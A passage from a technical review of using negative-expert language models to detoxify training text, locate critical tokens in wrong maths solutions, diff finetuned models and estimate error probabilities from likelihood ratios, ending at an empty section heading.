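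On WildBench, a test built from real user requests, students trained this way beat students trained on the chat model's ordinary answers in all nine teacher-student pairs, by 1.4 to 6.0 points. In six of the pairs, the teacher and student came from different model families. A language model acting as judge rated the two sets of training answers about equally good, so the gain probably didn't come from better answers. On MT-Bench, a smaller test, four of the nine pairs did slightly worse.

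Ichinose and colleagues also tested whether the text moves the weights in the predicted direction. They trained a base model on the answers and compared its weight change with the change from real chat training. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and almost exactly 0 for unrelated ones among billions of weights. It was 0.13 with one teacher and 0.15 with another, compared with 0.11 and 0.13 for ordinary answers. The text therefore carries some of the difference between the two models, but ordinary answers carry nearly as much, and in both cases most of the weight change is in other directions.

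Subtracting a model when generating training data can also change which skills the trained model learns. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 70 percent real and 30 percent synthetic text. Synthetic text made by subtracting a weaker model helped more on tasks that need reasoning, such as keeping track of objects in a story, while text sampled without the subtraction helped more with grammar.

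### SoCD: rewriting a toxic corpus

UniDetox adds new text, while Shao and colleagues clean the toxic text itself. Their method, Soft Contrastive Decoding (SoCD), gives each toxic passage to a language model with instructions to rewrite it acceptably. The rewriter is Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. The negative expert is the 0.5-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on the same hate speech. For each token of the rewrite, SoCD takes four steps:

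1. Measure the distance δ between the two models' probabilities for the next token, and turn it into a strength between 0 and 1: α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)).
2. Set k to α times the size of the vocabulary, but no lower than 10 and no higher than half the vocabulary.
3. Among the tokens that the negative expert rates higher than the rewriter does, mark the k with the largest log p⁻ − log p.
4. Change the logit of each marked token to z − α|z⁻| and leave all the others alone.

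For example, if the distance is 0.5, α is 0.29 and k is about 43,000 in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The mask can therefore be very broad. Both the mask and the penalty grow when the two models disagree, so nobody has to choose a contrast strength by hand.

The penalty in the last step has a mathematical weakness that ordinary subtraction doesn't. Adding the same number to all of the negative expert's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, but it changes |z⁻| and therefore the penalty. A marked token whose negative-expert logit is near zero gets almost no penalty, even if the negative expert gives it a much higher probability than the rewriter does.

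The rewriter produces 18 versions of each passage, three at each of six levels of randomness. The program scores each version for non-toxicity, using Detoxify, and for similarity in meaning to the original, then keeps the version with the highest average. Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on 640 of the rewritten texts. The table gives toxicity probabilities on ToxiGen, now scored by Detoxify.

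| Training text | OPT-6.7B | Falcon-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| UniDetox | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Rewrites, instructions only | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Rewrites with ordinary subtraction | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Rewrites with SoCD | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Asking a model to rewrite the text accounts for most of the improvement. Adding SoCD helped by 0.03 to 0.07, and ordinary subtraction did better than SoCD on LLaMA2. SoCD made a much larger difference in a separate test on GPT-2 XL with one rewrite per passage, lowering the toxicity probability from 0.48 with instructions alone to 0.26. However, it barely helped when the rewriter had 7 billion parameters, because that model followed the instructions well enough by itself. Negative experts may therefore become less useful as rewriters improve.

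The cleaned text also lowered toxicity in two newer models, from 0.39 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.55 to 0.20 for LLaMA3.1-8B. Both lost about three points on MMLU, a smaller loss than with UniDetox. Writing quality fell more, with LLaMA2's perplexity rising from 7.5 to about 19 and its variety of two-word sequences falling by almost half.

Detoxify is used both to select the rewrites and to score the models trained on them, so the scores may exaggerate the improvement. For example, one source text used a slur to say that Jews are in charge, and its published rewrite says that "the Jews have taken control". The rewrite removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory, in words that a negative expert is unlikely to penalise much. Half of each version's score depends on keeping the original meaning, so removing such a claim tends to lower the score. A model trained on these rewrites could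 learn to express the same hatred in more polite language.

Shao and colleagues intend the method for cleaning the huge text collections that language models are first trained on. They didn't test that use in their experiments, where they fine-tuned finished models on 640 passages.

### What fixed text gains and loses

Once the text exists, a developer needs neither the negative expert nor a shared vocabulary. Text generated with GPT-2 XL worked on models that split words differently, while methods that compare predictions token by token can't be used directly across such models. Lu and colleagues needed about 4.4 hours of computing to prepare four models with UniDetox. Preparing them for decoding with negative experts or for task arithmetic took 23.5 hours, because each model needed its own toxic copy.

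A model trained on UniDetox or SoCD text has to be trained again to change the strength of the effect. With a negative expert, a moderator who needs the model to quote an abusive message can set α to zero for that request. Task arithmetic keeps some of this flexibility, since changing λ only requires recomputing the weights.

The negative expert's mistakes also carry over into the training data. According to an automatic classifier, 51 percent of GPT-2 XL's plain samples leaned left politically and 23 percent leaned right, while UniDetox's texts were 45 percent left and 30 percent right. Lu and colleagues welcome this as a better balance, but it is a side effect of subtracting hate speech, and every model trained on the texts may inherit it. If a negative expert mistook a dialect for abuse, models could inherit that mistake too, and removing the expert afterwards would not undo the training.

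As with the in-model anti-expert, the finished model doesn't provide the ratio p/p⁻. Using that ratio to warn of possible errors requires keeping both original models.

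## 2024 to 2026: Scoring the tokens at which an answer goes wrong

The two models can also score existing text. One pass through each model gives two probabilities for every token. A token that is much more probable under a model trained on wrong answers than under one trained on right answers may mark where the answer went wrong.

Diagnosing where an answer goes wrong requires scores that can be compared across token positions, whereas steering only requires ranking the candidates for one position. Checking those scores also requires an independent way to find the token that made the answer wrong.

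### The token after which nothing succeeds

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, based their check on the results of many continuations. They took wrong solutions that Llama-3-8B had written to GSM8K problems and treated each one as follows:

1. Cut the solution after its first token, let the model finish it 64 times, and record how often the final answer is right.
2. Repeat this after every later token.
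3. Call a token critical if it is the first after which the success rate falls to zero and stays near zero.

In one solution, the critical token was "owed". Most continuations from it reached a wrong answer, but replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

Lin and colleagues then made the model replace the critical token in 100 wrong solutions and continue from there. A single continuation succeeded 31 percent of the time, compared with almost never before the change. With 64 attempts per solution, at least one succeeded for 90 percent of the solutions.

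Some improvement follows from the definition, because the success rate before a token is an average over everything the model might write next. If that rate is 20 percent, and the model writes "owed" 35 percent of the time and never succeeds afterwards, the other choices must succeed 31 percent of the time on average (0.20/0.65). The experiment's real finding is the size of the drop, since the success rate could instead have fallen gradually over many tokens.

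*Finding the Cracks* (2026) locates critical tokens by a different method, using paraphrases. As a control, it compares them with tokens picked at random from wrong solutions to competition problems. Replacing the critical tokens improved accuracy significantly more than replacing the random ones.

### Two models instead of 64 continuations

To avoid all this sampling, Lin and colleagues trained a positive and a negative expert. They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. The positive expert learned from one correct solution per problem, and the negative expert from the most frequent half of the wrong ones. Each token of a wrong solution then gets a score s, where

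log s = (1 + α) log p⁺ − α log p⁻ − log Z.

They set α (their β) to 1. Z normalizes the scores so that they add up to one across all possible tokens at that position. The formula is the usual one for subtracting a negative expert, with the positive expert as the target model. A token with a low s is suspicious, although s is a probability of writing the token, not of its being correct.

A weakness of s as a detector is that it is also low for any token to which the positive expert assigns a low probability. The probabilities in the table are invented. "Owed" and "paid" are the only candidates at one position, and "altogether" comes from another position, where the two experts assign the same probability to every token.

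| Token | p⁺ | p⁻ | Ratio p⁺/p⁻ | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owed | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.012 |
| paid | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.988 |
| altogether | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.010 |

"Altogether" gets the lowest score of the three, even though it is just an unusual way to continue and is equally common in right and wrong solutions. The plain ratio would have singled out "owed".

To test the score, Lin and colleagues picked out the lowest-scoring tokens in 100 wrong solutions from each of three models. DeepSeek-math-7B reached the right answer 20 percent of the time when it continued from these tokens and 35 percent of the time when it had to replace them. The two Llama 3 models improved similarly.

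The flagged tokens therefore matter, but they match the sampling measure only loosely. Almost no continuation succeeds after a truly critical token, but a fifth of those after the flagged tokens did. The test also lacks a random-token control, which matters because choosing again at almost any early position gives a wrong solution another chance.

Scoring tokens with two models takes far less computation than sampling. Sampling took an average of 581,425 extra tokens for each GSM8K solution and 7.6 million for each MATH solution. Lin and colleagues estimate that scoring 7,500 GSM8K solutions takes 0.002 percent as much computation. Their estimate includes training the experts but leaves out generating the 64 solutions per problem used as training data. Their figures imply solutions of about 135 tokens, so generating them adds roughly 65 million tokens and brings the total to about 1.5 percent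 of the computation for sampling.

### Using the score in preference training

Lin and colleagues wanted the scores mainly for training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the model before training. In a wrong solution, DPO pushes down every token, including the steps that were right. Their method, cDPO, gives each token of the wrong solution the weight 1 − s:

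γ Σ (1 − s) log(π/π₀).

Here π is the token's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the original model, and γ is a constant. A token counts fully when its score is near 0 and hardly at all when its score is near 1. Tokens in correct solutions keep equal weights, because most of them are fine.

The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-math-7B.

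| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 30.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 70.1% | 30.9% |
| DPO, better of two versions | 71.3% | 30.5% |
| RPO (DPO plus an ordinary next-token loss) | 75.4% | 32.3% |
| cDPO | 77.2% | 33.4% |

cDPO did best for every model on both tests, but its lead over RPO was often small. It was 0.4 points for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, and 0.2 points for DeepSeek-math on MATH500, which is one problem out of 500. Lin and colleagues also doubled the learning rate for cDPO to make up for the smaller weights. A run with the same weights shuffled among the tokens would separate the effect of finding the right tokens from the effect of these other changes.

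Better-controlled evidence that the choice of tokens matters comes from correct solutions. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced each token of a correct solution with the model's second and third choices separately, and let the model finish each time. If both replacements led to a wrong answer, they called the original token critical. They then fine-tuned on only the critical tokens, usually less than 12 percent of the total.

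Across eleven maths tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.2 percent after this training and 52.8 percent after training on every token. Training on the same number of tokens, chosen by the model's uncertainty, gave 55.4 percent. For Llama 3.1, the advantage over training on every token was only 0.5 points. The method needs no experts, but it has to generate one or two continuations for every token.

### Critical tokens are usually not the marked errors

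Lin and colleagues also compared critical tokens with the errors that people had marked. The two differed in 65 percent of the GSM8K cases and 87 percent of the MATH cases, so a detector that found every critical token would usually point to a different place from the one a person would mark.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Ann has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 10, so she has 26 left. A model writes: "Hmm, let's see. 3 + 12 = 15, and 15 − 10 = 5. Wait, each box holds 12." Several of these tokens could be more common in wrong solutions than in right ones, for different reasons:

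- The plus sign causes the error. Replacing it with a multiplication sign would probably rescue the solution.
- "Hmm" accompanies the error. The model may write it mostly on problems it finds difficult, and deleting it would not help.
- The "5" reveals the error. It is the correct result of a subtraction that started from the wrong number.
- "Wait" begins to repair the error.

A negative expert trained on whole wrong solutions learns all four patterns, because its training data doesn't mark which tokens made the answer wrong. The marked error can come before the critical token, since a model may recover from a false step, or after it, since a true but unhelpful remark can send a solution in the wrong direction.

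*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) examined false passages that annotators had marked in answers based on supplied documents. With measures of the model's uncertainty, the first token of a false passage was far easier to detect than the later ones. The ratio of two models' probabilities should behave similarly. If an answer wrongly names San Francisco, the two models may give "San" different probabilities, but both will give "Francisco" a high probability after it.

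### "Wait" is commoner in wrong solutions

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of a token that accompanies errors and also helps to correct them. They studied models that write long chains of reasoning and measured the probability of each word at the start of a new paragraph. For R1-32B, a DeepSeek model, "Wait" had an average probability of 25.75 percent in solutions with wrong final answers and 15.40 percent in those with correct ones. "Alternatively" followed the same pattern, at 8.98 and 3.74 percent, while "Therefore" was more common in correct solutions.

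If a positive and a negative expert reproduced these averages, the ratio p⁺/p⁻ for "Wait" would be 0.6, so a detector would count the word as evidence of error. Steering with both experts at α = 1 would cut its weight by 40 percent relative to a word to which both assign the same probability.

However, "Wait" often starts a useful correction. Hwang and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning at many points and measured the probability it gave to the right answer. In successful solutions, this probability tended to jump suddenly. A "Wait" before the jump usually introduced a new idea or a revision, and one after it usually introduced a check of the result.

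They also suppressed whole groups of words and measured average accuracy on three tests of maths and science.

| Words suppressed | R1-32B | QwQ-32B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| Those typical of correct solutions | 80.2% | 73.2% | 74.9% |
| Those typical of wrong solutions | 77.3% | 70.1% | 71.2% |

Removing the words typical of wrong solutions harmed R1-32B and QwQ-32B more than removing those typical of correct ones. The exception was s1.1-32B, which had learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it imitates these words without using them well. They describe their analysis as correlational, and because each group contained several words, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of "Wait".

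The same words can still help judge a finished solution. Hwang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem in a maths competition and discarded the 20 percent in which words typical of errors were most prominent. Compared with a majority vote over all the solutions, accuracy rose from 63.3 to 70.0 percent for QwQ-32B and from 53.3 to 56.7 percent for s1.1-32B, and stayed at 60.0 percent for R1-32B. The competition has only 30 problems, so QwQ-32B gained two problems and s1.1-32B gained one.

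### Accuracy on steps and whole answers

Related ratios have been poor at finding the exact step where a solution fails. The standard test is ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. A detector must find that step or report that there is none. ProcessBench defines the F1 score as the harmonic mean of the detector's accuracy on wrong solutions and on correct ones.

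The ratio-based detectors tested on it are implicit reward models. A developer trains a model to distinguish right from wrong solutions, using only the final result, then compares its probabilities with those of the original model. Tokens that became less probable during training count as evidence of error. The trained model acts as a positive expert, with no negative expert involved.

*SCAN* (2025) reports average F1 scores of 31.2 and 31.3 for two versions of one such model, EurusPRM. On GSM8K problems, the second version found the first error in 51 percent of wrong solutions but marked only 44 percent of correct ones as error-free. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the figures were 23 and 19 percent, so it reported an error in about four out of five correct solutions.

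*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) compares two ways to sum the log-likelihood ratio for another implicit reward model. Summing over the whole solution so far gave an average F1 of 23.8, and summing over only the current step gave 25.4. Earlier steps can dominate the running total, as with GeDi on long texts, but excluding them raised F1 only slightly.

Choosing between complete answers is much easier. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one expert on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong ones. Their method, Likra, picks the answer with the highest log-likelihood ratio. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

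| Scoring model | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| Positive expert alone | 66.3% | 84.7% |
| Positive expert minus negative expert | 81.2% | 96.3% |

Increasing the negative expert's training set from 64 to 128 wrong answers raised accuracy on ARC by almost 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. The positive expert was barely needed, since subtracting the negative expert from the original model worked about as well.

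Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the model must already have had the knowledge. But the negative expert could also have learned how the test's wrong answers are written. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings. Even using unrelated HellaSwag endings as the wrong answers to ARC questions raised ARC accuracy to about 70 percent.

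One comparison supports their explanation for ARC. Training the expert on wrong answers taken from other ARC questions helped less than training it on those written for the question itself, though both have much the same style. The expert therefore learned something beyond style from plausible mistakes. Hamdan and Yuret tested the method only on multiple-choice questions and say that it can't easily generate text.

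### Reading what tuning taught a model

A low score is easier to interpret if one knows what the negative expert has learned. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, developed a way to find out what tuning has taught a model without seeing its training data. Contrastive decoding diffing (CDD) treats the tuned model as the target and subtracts the original from it, so the generated text exaggerates whatever tuning changed. It works as follows:

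1. Feed both models raw text, without the formatting that marks a conversation with a user.
2. Start with an opening that suggests no topic: nothing at all, "The", "In", "A" or "It".
3. Generate up to 300 tokens with the usual formula, at α = 1 and κ = 0.1.
4. Repeat this ten times for each opening, and have a language model describe what the 50 texts have in common.

The main test used four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had tuned each on five sets of synthetic documents containing false facts. One set described an invented 12–0 vote to recommend a drug for the nerve disease ALS. Given the opening "The", a tuned model wrote about the drug by name and repeated the vote count and the invented 37 percent reduction in functional decline.

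A second language model graded each description from 1 to 5, where 4 required at least two specific facts and 2 meant only the general topic. CDD averaged at least 4 for 16 of the 20 combinations of model and document set. A rival method that reads the models' internal activity averaged 2.42 and took about 170 times as long on the smaller models. CDD scored higher in 18 combinations. (The paper counts 19, but its table has a tie in one of them.)

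Sampling from the tuned model without subtraction already revealed a good deal. Brzozowski and colleagues varied both settings for two of the models.

| Average grade | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No subtraction, best κ | 3.71 | 3.13 |
| CDD with the default settings | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| CDD with the best settings | 4.49 | 4.36 |

The larger model did best with no plausibility constraint. At κ = 0.5 its grade fell below 2, because the constraint removed the words that tuning had made more likely.

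CDD also exposed material that nobody had meant to teach. An invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, appeared in its texts on all five subjects, as a baking researcher, a neurologist and a software executive, among others. The model that wrote the training documents had reused her name, which appeared in 25 to 56 percent of the documents on four of the subjects. On baking, it appeared in only 0.5 percent of the documents but 49 percent of CDD's texts, so CDD's output is a poor guide to how common something was in training.

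Brzozowski and colleagues did not test a negative expert, but the procedure would be the same. The negative expert takes the place of the tuned model, and the model it started from is subtracted:

softmax((1 + α)z⁻ − αz).

The resulting texts would exaggerate what the expert penalises. If the expert was trained on toxic comments, a reader could check whether the texts contain mostly insults or also harmless dialect and the names of minority groups. If it was trained on false answers, the texts might share a typical length or a stock phrase. Reversing the subtraction shows what the expert promotes, such as the newspaper style in UniDetox.

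The results may be less specific for an expert trained on 10,000 unrelated false answers than for the invented facts, because thousands of documents repeated those facts, while the false answers share no common claim. But in a test on four existing reasoning datasets, CDD recovered the question format and the type of task, and it identified all four datasets when a model was trained on them together. CDD needs the full logits of both models, which anyone who has trained a negative expert from an open model already has.

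## When the score can and cannot be read as a probability of error

The ratio of two models' probabilities is enough to pick the most suspicious of several answers. Deciding whether to publish an answer requires knowing how likely it is to be wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio yields that probability only if certain conditions hold, and existing methods violate most of them.

### The ideal case

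Suppose every text comes from one of two sources, bad text or good text, and the two experts reproduce these sources perfectly. Write P⁻ and P⁺ for the probabilities they give to a whole text, and r for log P⁻ − log P⁺, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of bad text. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds of bad = log(π/(1 − π)) + r.

The odds that a text is bad are the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is good. If 10 percent of texts are bad, the odds before reading are 1 to 9. A text with r = 3 is about 20 times as probable under the negative expert, so the odds rise to about 20 to 9, a probability of 69 percent.

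Many methods have no positive expert and compare the negative expert with the target model instead. That also works if the target's probability P is an exact mixture of the two sources,

P = πP⁻ + (1 − π)P⁺.

The bad source contributes πP⁻ to this total, so

P(bad | text) = πP⁻/P.

Removing the bad source means subtracting its contribution and rescaling the remainder:

P⁺ = (P − πP⁻)/(1 − π).

This formula subtracts probabilities, whereas most negative-expert methods subtract logarithms. The table compares the two on an invented example where only two words can follow "That idea is" and π is 0.1.

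| Token | p⁻ | p⁺ | Target p | Subtracting probabilities | Subtracting logarithms, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| mistaken | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.974 |

If 10 percent of a model's training text comes from a bad source, and "stupid" has probability 0.1 in good text (p⁺) and 0.5 in bad text (p⁻), the model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. The probability that "stupid" comes from the bad source is then 0.05/0.14, or 36 percent. Subtracting 0.1p⁻ from the model's probability p and dividing by 0.9 recovers p⁺ exactly. Contrastive decoding instead subtracts logarithms, scoring each word by (1 + α) log p − α log p⁻. If there is only one other possible word, α = 1 leaves "stupid" with about a quarter of the probability it has in good text. An α of 0.21 would give the right answer here, but if p⁻ were 0.9 and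 0.1 for the two words and p⁺ were 0.5 for both, the right α would be 0.08. No single α therefore removes the bad source in every case.

Even the exact formula needs a different π at each token. The mixture describes whole texts, so the weight on the negative expert at any position is the probability that the text so far is bad. If a text opens with an insult that is 81 times as probable under the negative expert as under the other component of the mixture, that weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

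The result is also the probability that the text came from a particular source, not the probability that a particular token is wrong. Most tokens in a wrong solution are correct, and a word such as "Wait" can be typical of wrong solutions while helping to repair them.

### The contrast strength is not a base rate

Unlike the other methods, DETOXIGEN subtracts probabilities. Its formula, (1 + α)p − αp⁻, matches the exact removal formula if α = π/(1 − π). Its setting of α = 5 would then mean that 83 percent of GPT-2's text is toxic. The DExperts measurements suggest a figure closer to 3 percent, which would make α 0.03.

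Niu and colleagues chose α by trying the whole numbers from 1 to 9 on 1,000 prompts and looking for the best balance between toxicity and fluency, not by matching it to a base rate. Increasing α from 1 to 5 lowered the toxicity probability from 0.172 to 0.115 and raised perplexity from 22.5 to 26.7. If α described a mixture, these two settings would mean that 50 and 83 percent of the same model's text was toxic.

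In a true mixture, p is never smaller than πp⁻, so the formula would never produce the negative values that DETOXIGEN sets to zero. Other researchers also chose α for output quality, and it has no probabilistic meaning in their methods either.

### One ratio, many probabilities

A text that is 20 times as probable under the negative expert as under the positive one can be almost certain to be bad or almost certain to be good, depending on how common bad text is.

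| Share of bad texts | Probability of bad at a ratio of 20 | Ratio needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 19 |
| 10% | 69% | 171 |
| 1% | 17% | 1,881 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18,981 |

Successful steering also lowers the base rate of toxicity. If it cuts the toxic share from 2.9 to 0.5 percent, as the DExperts experiment roughly suggests, a likelihood ratio of 20 means a 37 percent chance of toxicity before steering and 9 percent after.

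Each factual or mathematical question has its own base rate of error. If a model gets an easy question wrong 5 percent of the time and a hard one wrong 95 percent of the time, a ratio of 20 gives a 51 percent probability of error on the easy question and 99.7 percent on the hard one. Using a single base rate π for the whole test would give both answers the same probability.

Training data often hides this issue. To train its detectors, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* sampled five solutions to each problem, kept only problems with both right and wrong solutions, and took one of each. Half of the training solutions were therefore wrong, regardless of how often the model fails in practice. The paper acknowledges that its score would be a success probability only with unfiltered samples and without the safety margin it adds between the classes. When it later updates the detector on new solutions,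 it corrects for the base rate by shifting the boundary for each problem by the log-odds of the model's measured accuracy.

### Probabilities above one

The mixture formula can give probabilities above 1 when the target model isn't a mixture of good and bad text. Suppose π is 0.01 and a text has 50 tokens, whose log-probabilities are on average 0.2 nats higher under the negative expert than under the target. The difference over the whole text is 10 nats, so P⁻/P is about 22,000 and πP⁻/P is about 220.

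In a true mixture, P⁻/P could never exceed 1/π, which is 100 here (4.6 nats on a log scale). The ratio passes that limit at the text's 24th token. Capping the computed probability at one would hide the error without correcting it.

With a positive expert, the odds formula always returns a number between 0 and 1. For example, 10 nats of evidence against the positive expert gives 99.6 percent. This figure may still be unreliable, because it comes from adding up small differences, and adding up the same kind of differences drove GeDi's class probabilities to 0 or 1 in long texts.

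Some of those differences have nothing to do with errors. Suppose the negative expert has learned a chattier style and assigns a harmless text in that style 0.05 nats more per token than the other model does. After 100 tokens, the text is 148 times as probable under the negative expert as under the other model. At a base rate of 1 percent, the formula would give this text a 60 percent chance of being bad.

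### How accurate is the ratio?

The derivation assumes that both experts are exact, but they are separate models with separate errors, and division magnifies small errors in small probabilities. If a token has a true p⁺ of 0.001 and the positive expert gives it 0.0001, the error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but dividing by it makes the ratio ten times too large. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of estimating two distributions separately and then comparing them.

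Training the negative expert for too long can have a similar effect. If extra training doubles every log-likelihood ratio, a likelihood ratio of 20 becomes 400, and at even prior odds a probability of 95 percent becomes 99.8 percent. The texts stay in the same order, so a ranking test would not reveal the change.

An alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart and compute the ratio from its output. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) showed that this method has difficulty when the two kinds of data are very different. A classifier can then separate the training examples almost perfectly even if its ratios are badly wrong, so training does little to correct them. In the paper's experiments, the problem began when the average log-likelihood ratio exceeded about 20 nats. At 0.2 nats per token, a text reaches that after 100 tokens.

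In one test, Rhodes and colleagues had to estimate only one number from 10,000 samples, and the result was still far from the correct value. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains the failure with two bell curves, centred at m and −m. The true log-ratio at a point x is 2mx. With m = 3 and x = 0.5, it is 3 nats, or odds of about 20 to 1. But if the samples from the two curves happen not to overlap, the classifier can keep improving its training score by steepening its slope. A slope of 60 instead of 6 would give odds of about ten trillion to one at the same point.

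Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets, estimate the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiply the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out that each estimator is trained on its own intermediate data but later applied to data from the two ends of the chain. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch and did not find it harmful in their experiments, but the later paper reports that it can make the final ratio significantly inaccurate.

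Scoring a target model's answers adds another mismatch, because the answers come from neither expert. Amalanshu and colleagues prove a limit on how precisely the average log-ratio can be estimated over text from such a third source. Let S be the mean of the average log-ratios in each direction, which measures how far apart the two experts are, and let N be the number of sampled texts. Even with perfect experts, a method that guarantees 99 percent confidence intervals for every possible target will produce an interval at least 2S/N wide at least 92 percent of the time. With S = 100 nats and N = 50, that width is 4 nats, or a factor of about 55 in the ratio.

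This bound applies to an average, not to the score of one text, and Amalanshu and colleagues call it weak because real intervals may be much wider. They suggest including samples from the third source when training the estimator, which reduced its error on their benchmarks. For a negative expert, that would mean training the estimator on the target model's own good and bad answers.

### Unfamiliar errors and unfamiliar wording

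A negative expert does not help detect errors unlike those in its training data. Suppose it was trained on false biographies and the target model makes an arithmetic mistake. If both experts assign the mistake the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the formula returns the base rate. If the wrong answer is also written in the style of correct ones, the ratio could be 0.5. The formula would then lower the estimated chance of error from a base rate of 10 percent to about 5 percent.

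New wording can be as big a problem as a new kind of error. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of scoring answers, using the same language models, data and training loss. The log-ratio scorer measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The plain scorer adds a layer that computes a score from the model's internal representation of the answer.

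In a controlled test, researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both scorers to prefer agreement. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the plain scorer still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-ratio scorer ranked only about 2 percent correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

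Their explanation is that making one wording more probable can make others less probable, even ones with the same meaning. The plain scorer avoids this because its internal representations of paraphrases are similar.

The table gives the share of pairs that each scorer ranked correctly in a larger test, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Plain scorer | Log-ratio scorer |
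|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar answers | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers from another collection | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row shows the risk of testing a detector on only one dataset. The log-ratio scorer fell from 97 percent to near chance on another collection of maths answers. Two experts trained separately probably have the same weakness, because they also assign probability to exact wordings. They might still behave differently, since Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

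### Comparing candidates is not checking them

Steering methods end with a softmax over the candidate tokens, which makes the probabilities add up to one even if every candidate is wrong. In the Derrick Rose example, if the plausibility constraint had removed the correct answer, "One", the remaining weights of 0.3375 for "Two" and 0.0900 for "Three" would have given the wrong answer "Two" a probability of 79 percent.

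The opposite can happen when several tokens are acceptable. If "paid" and "gave" would both continue a solution correctly and have equal weights, neither can score above 50 percent. The score that Lin and colleagues used to find critical tokens has the same limitation, because it also sums to one across the candidates at each position.

### The case for ratios

Ratios can still rank answers well, even when the underlying model can't produce the correct ones. Razin and colleagues trained scorers to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The log-ratio scorer ranked 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for the plain scorer, although the underlying model could not generate a single correct route. The log-ratio scorer also generalised better from chat to maths and code, where it led by 10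 points after training on chat.

Ratios can also do nearly as well as plain scorers at choosing among complete solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* used each scorer to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On average, 46.7 percent of the picks were correct with the standard log-ratio scorer and 47.3 percent with a strong plain scorer.

It is weak at finding the wrong step partly because training fixes only the total log-ratio of a finished solution, which the model can distribute among the steps in many ways. Four steps that score 2, 0, 0 and 0 have the same total as four that score 5, −4, 3 and −2. The paper therefore trains the average log-ratio at every point in the solution to predict the final result. On ProcessBench, this raised the average F1 from 25.4 to 39.1 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 42.2 to 45.6 for the 8-billion-parameter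 model. A contrastive score in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also ranked correct steps above wrong ones more reliably than two alternatives, though the scores of correct and wrong steps still overlapped.

Comparing the probability of a text under each label can also classify it well when labels are scarce. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets, with training sets ranging from 128 examples to the full data. One was a language model that, like GeDi's guide, reads the text once under each label and picks the label that makes it most probable. At the largest model size they tested, this method beat a plain classifier with few examples, but its advantage shrank as the data grew. This fits the older finding that Krause and colleagues cited when they gave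 GeDi's guide extra training as a classifier.

The plain classifier was better calibrated. On a dataset of film reviews with five levels of sentiment, its probabilities were well calibrated at every sample size. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. Kasa and colleagues did not test pretrained models or changes of domain, so their results apply only indirectly to fine-tuned experts.

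### Why ranking is not calibration

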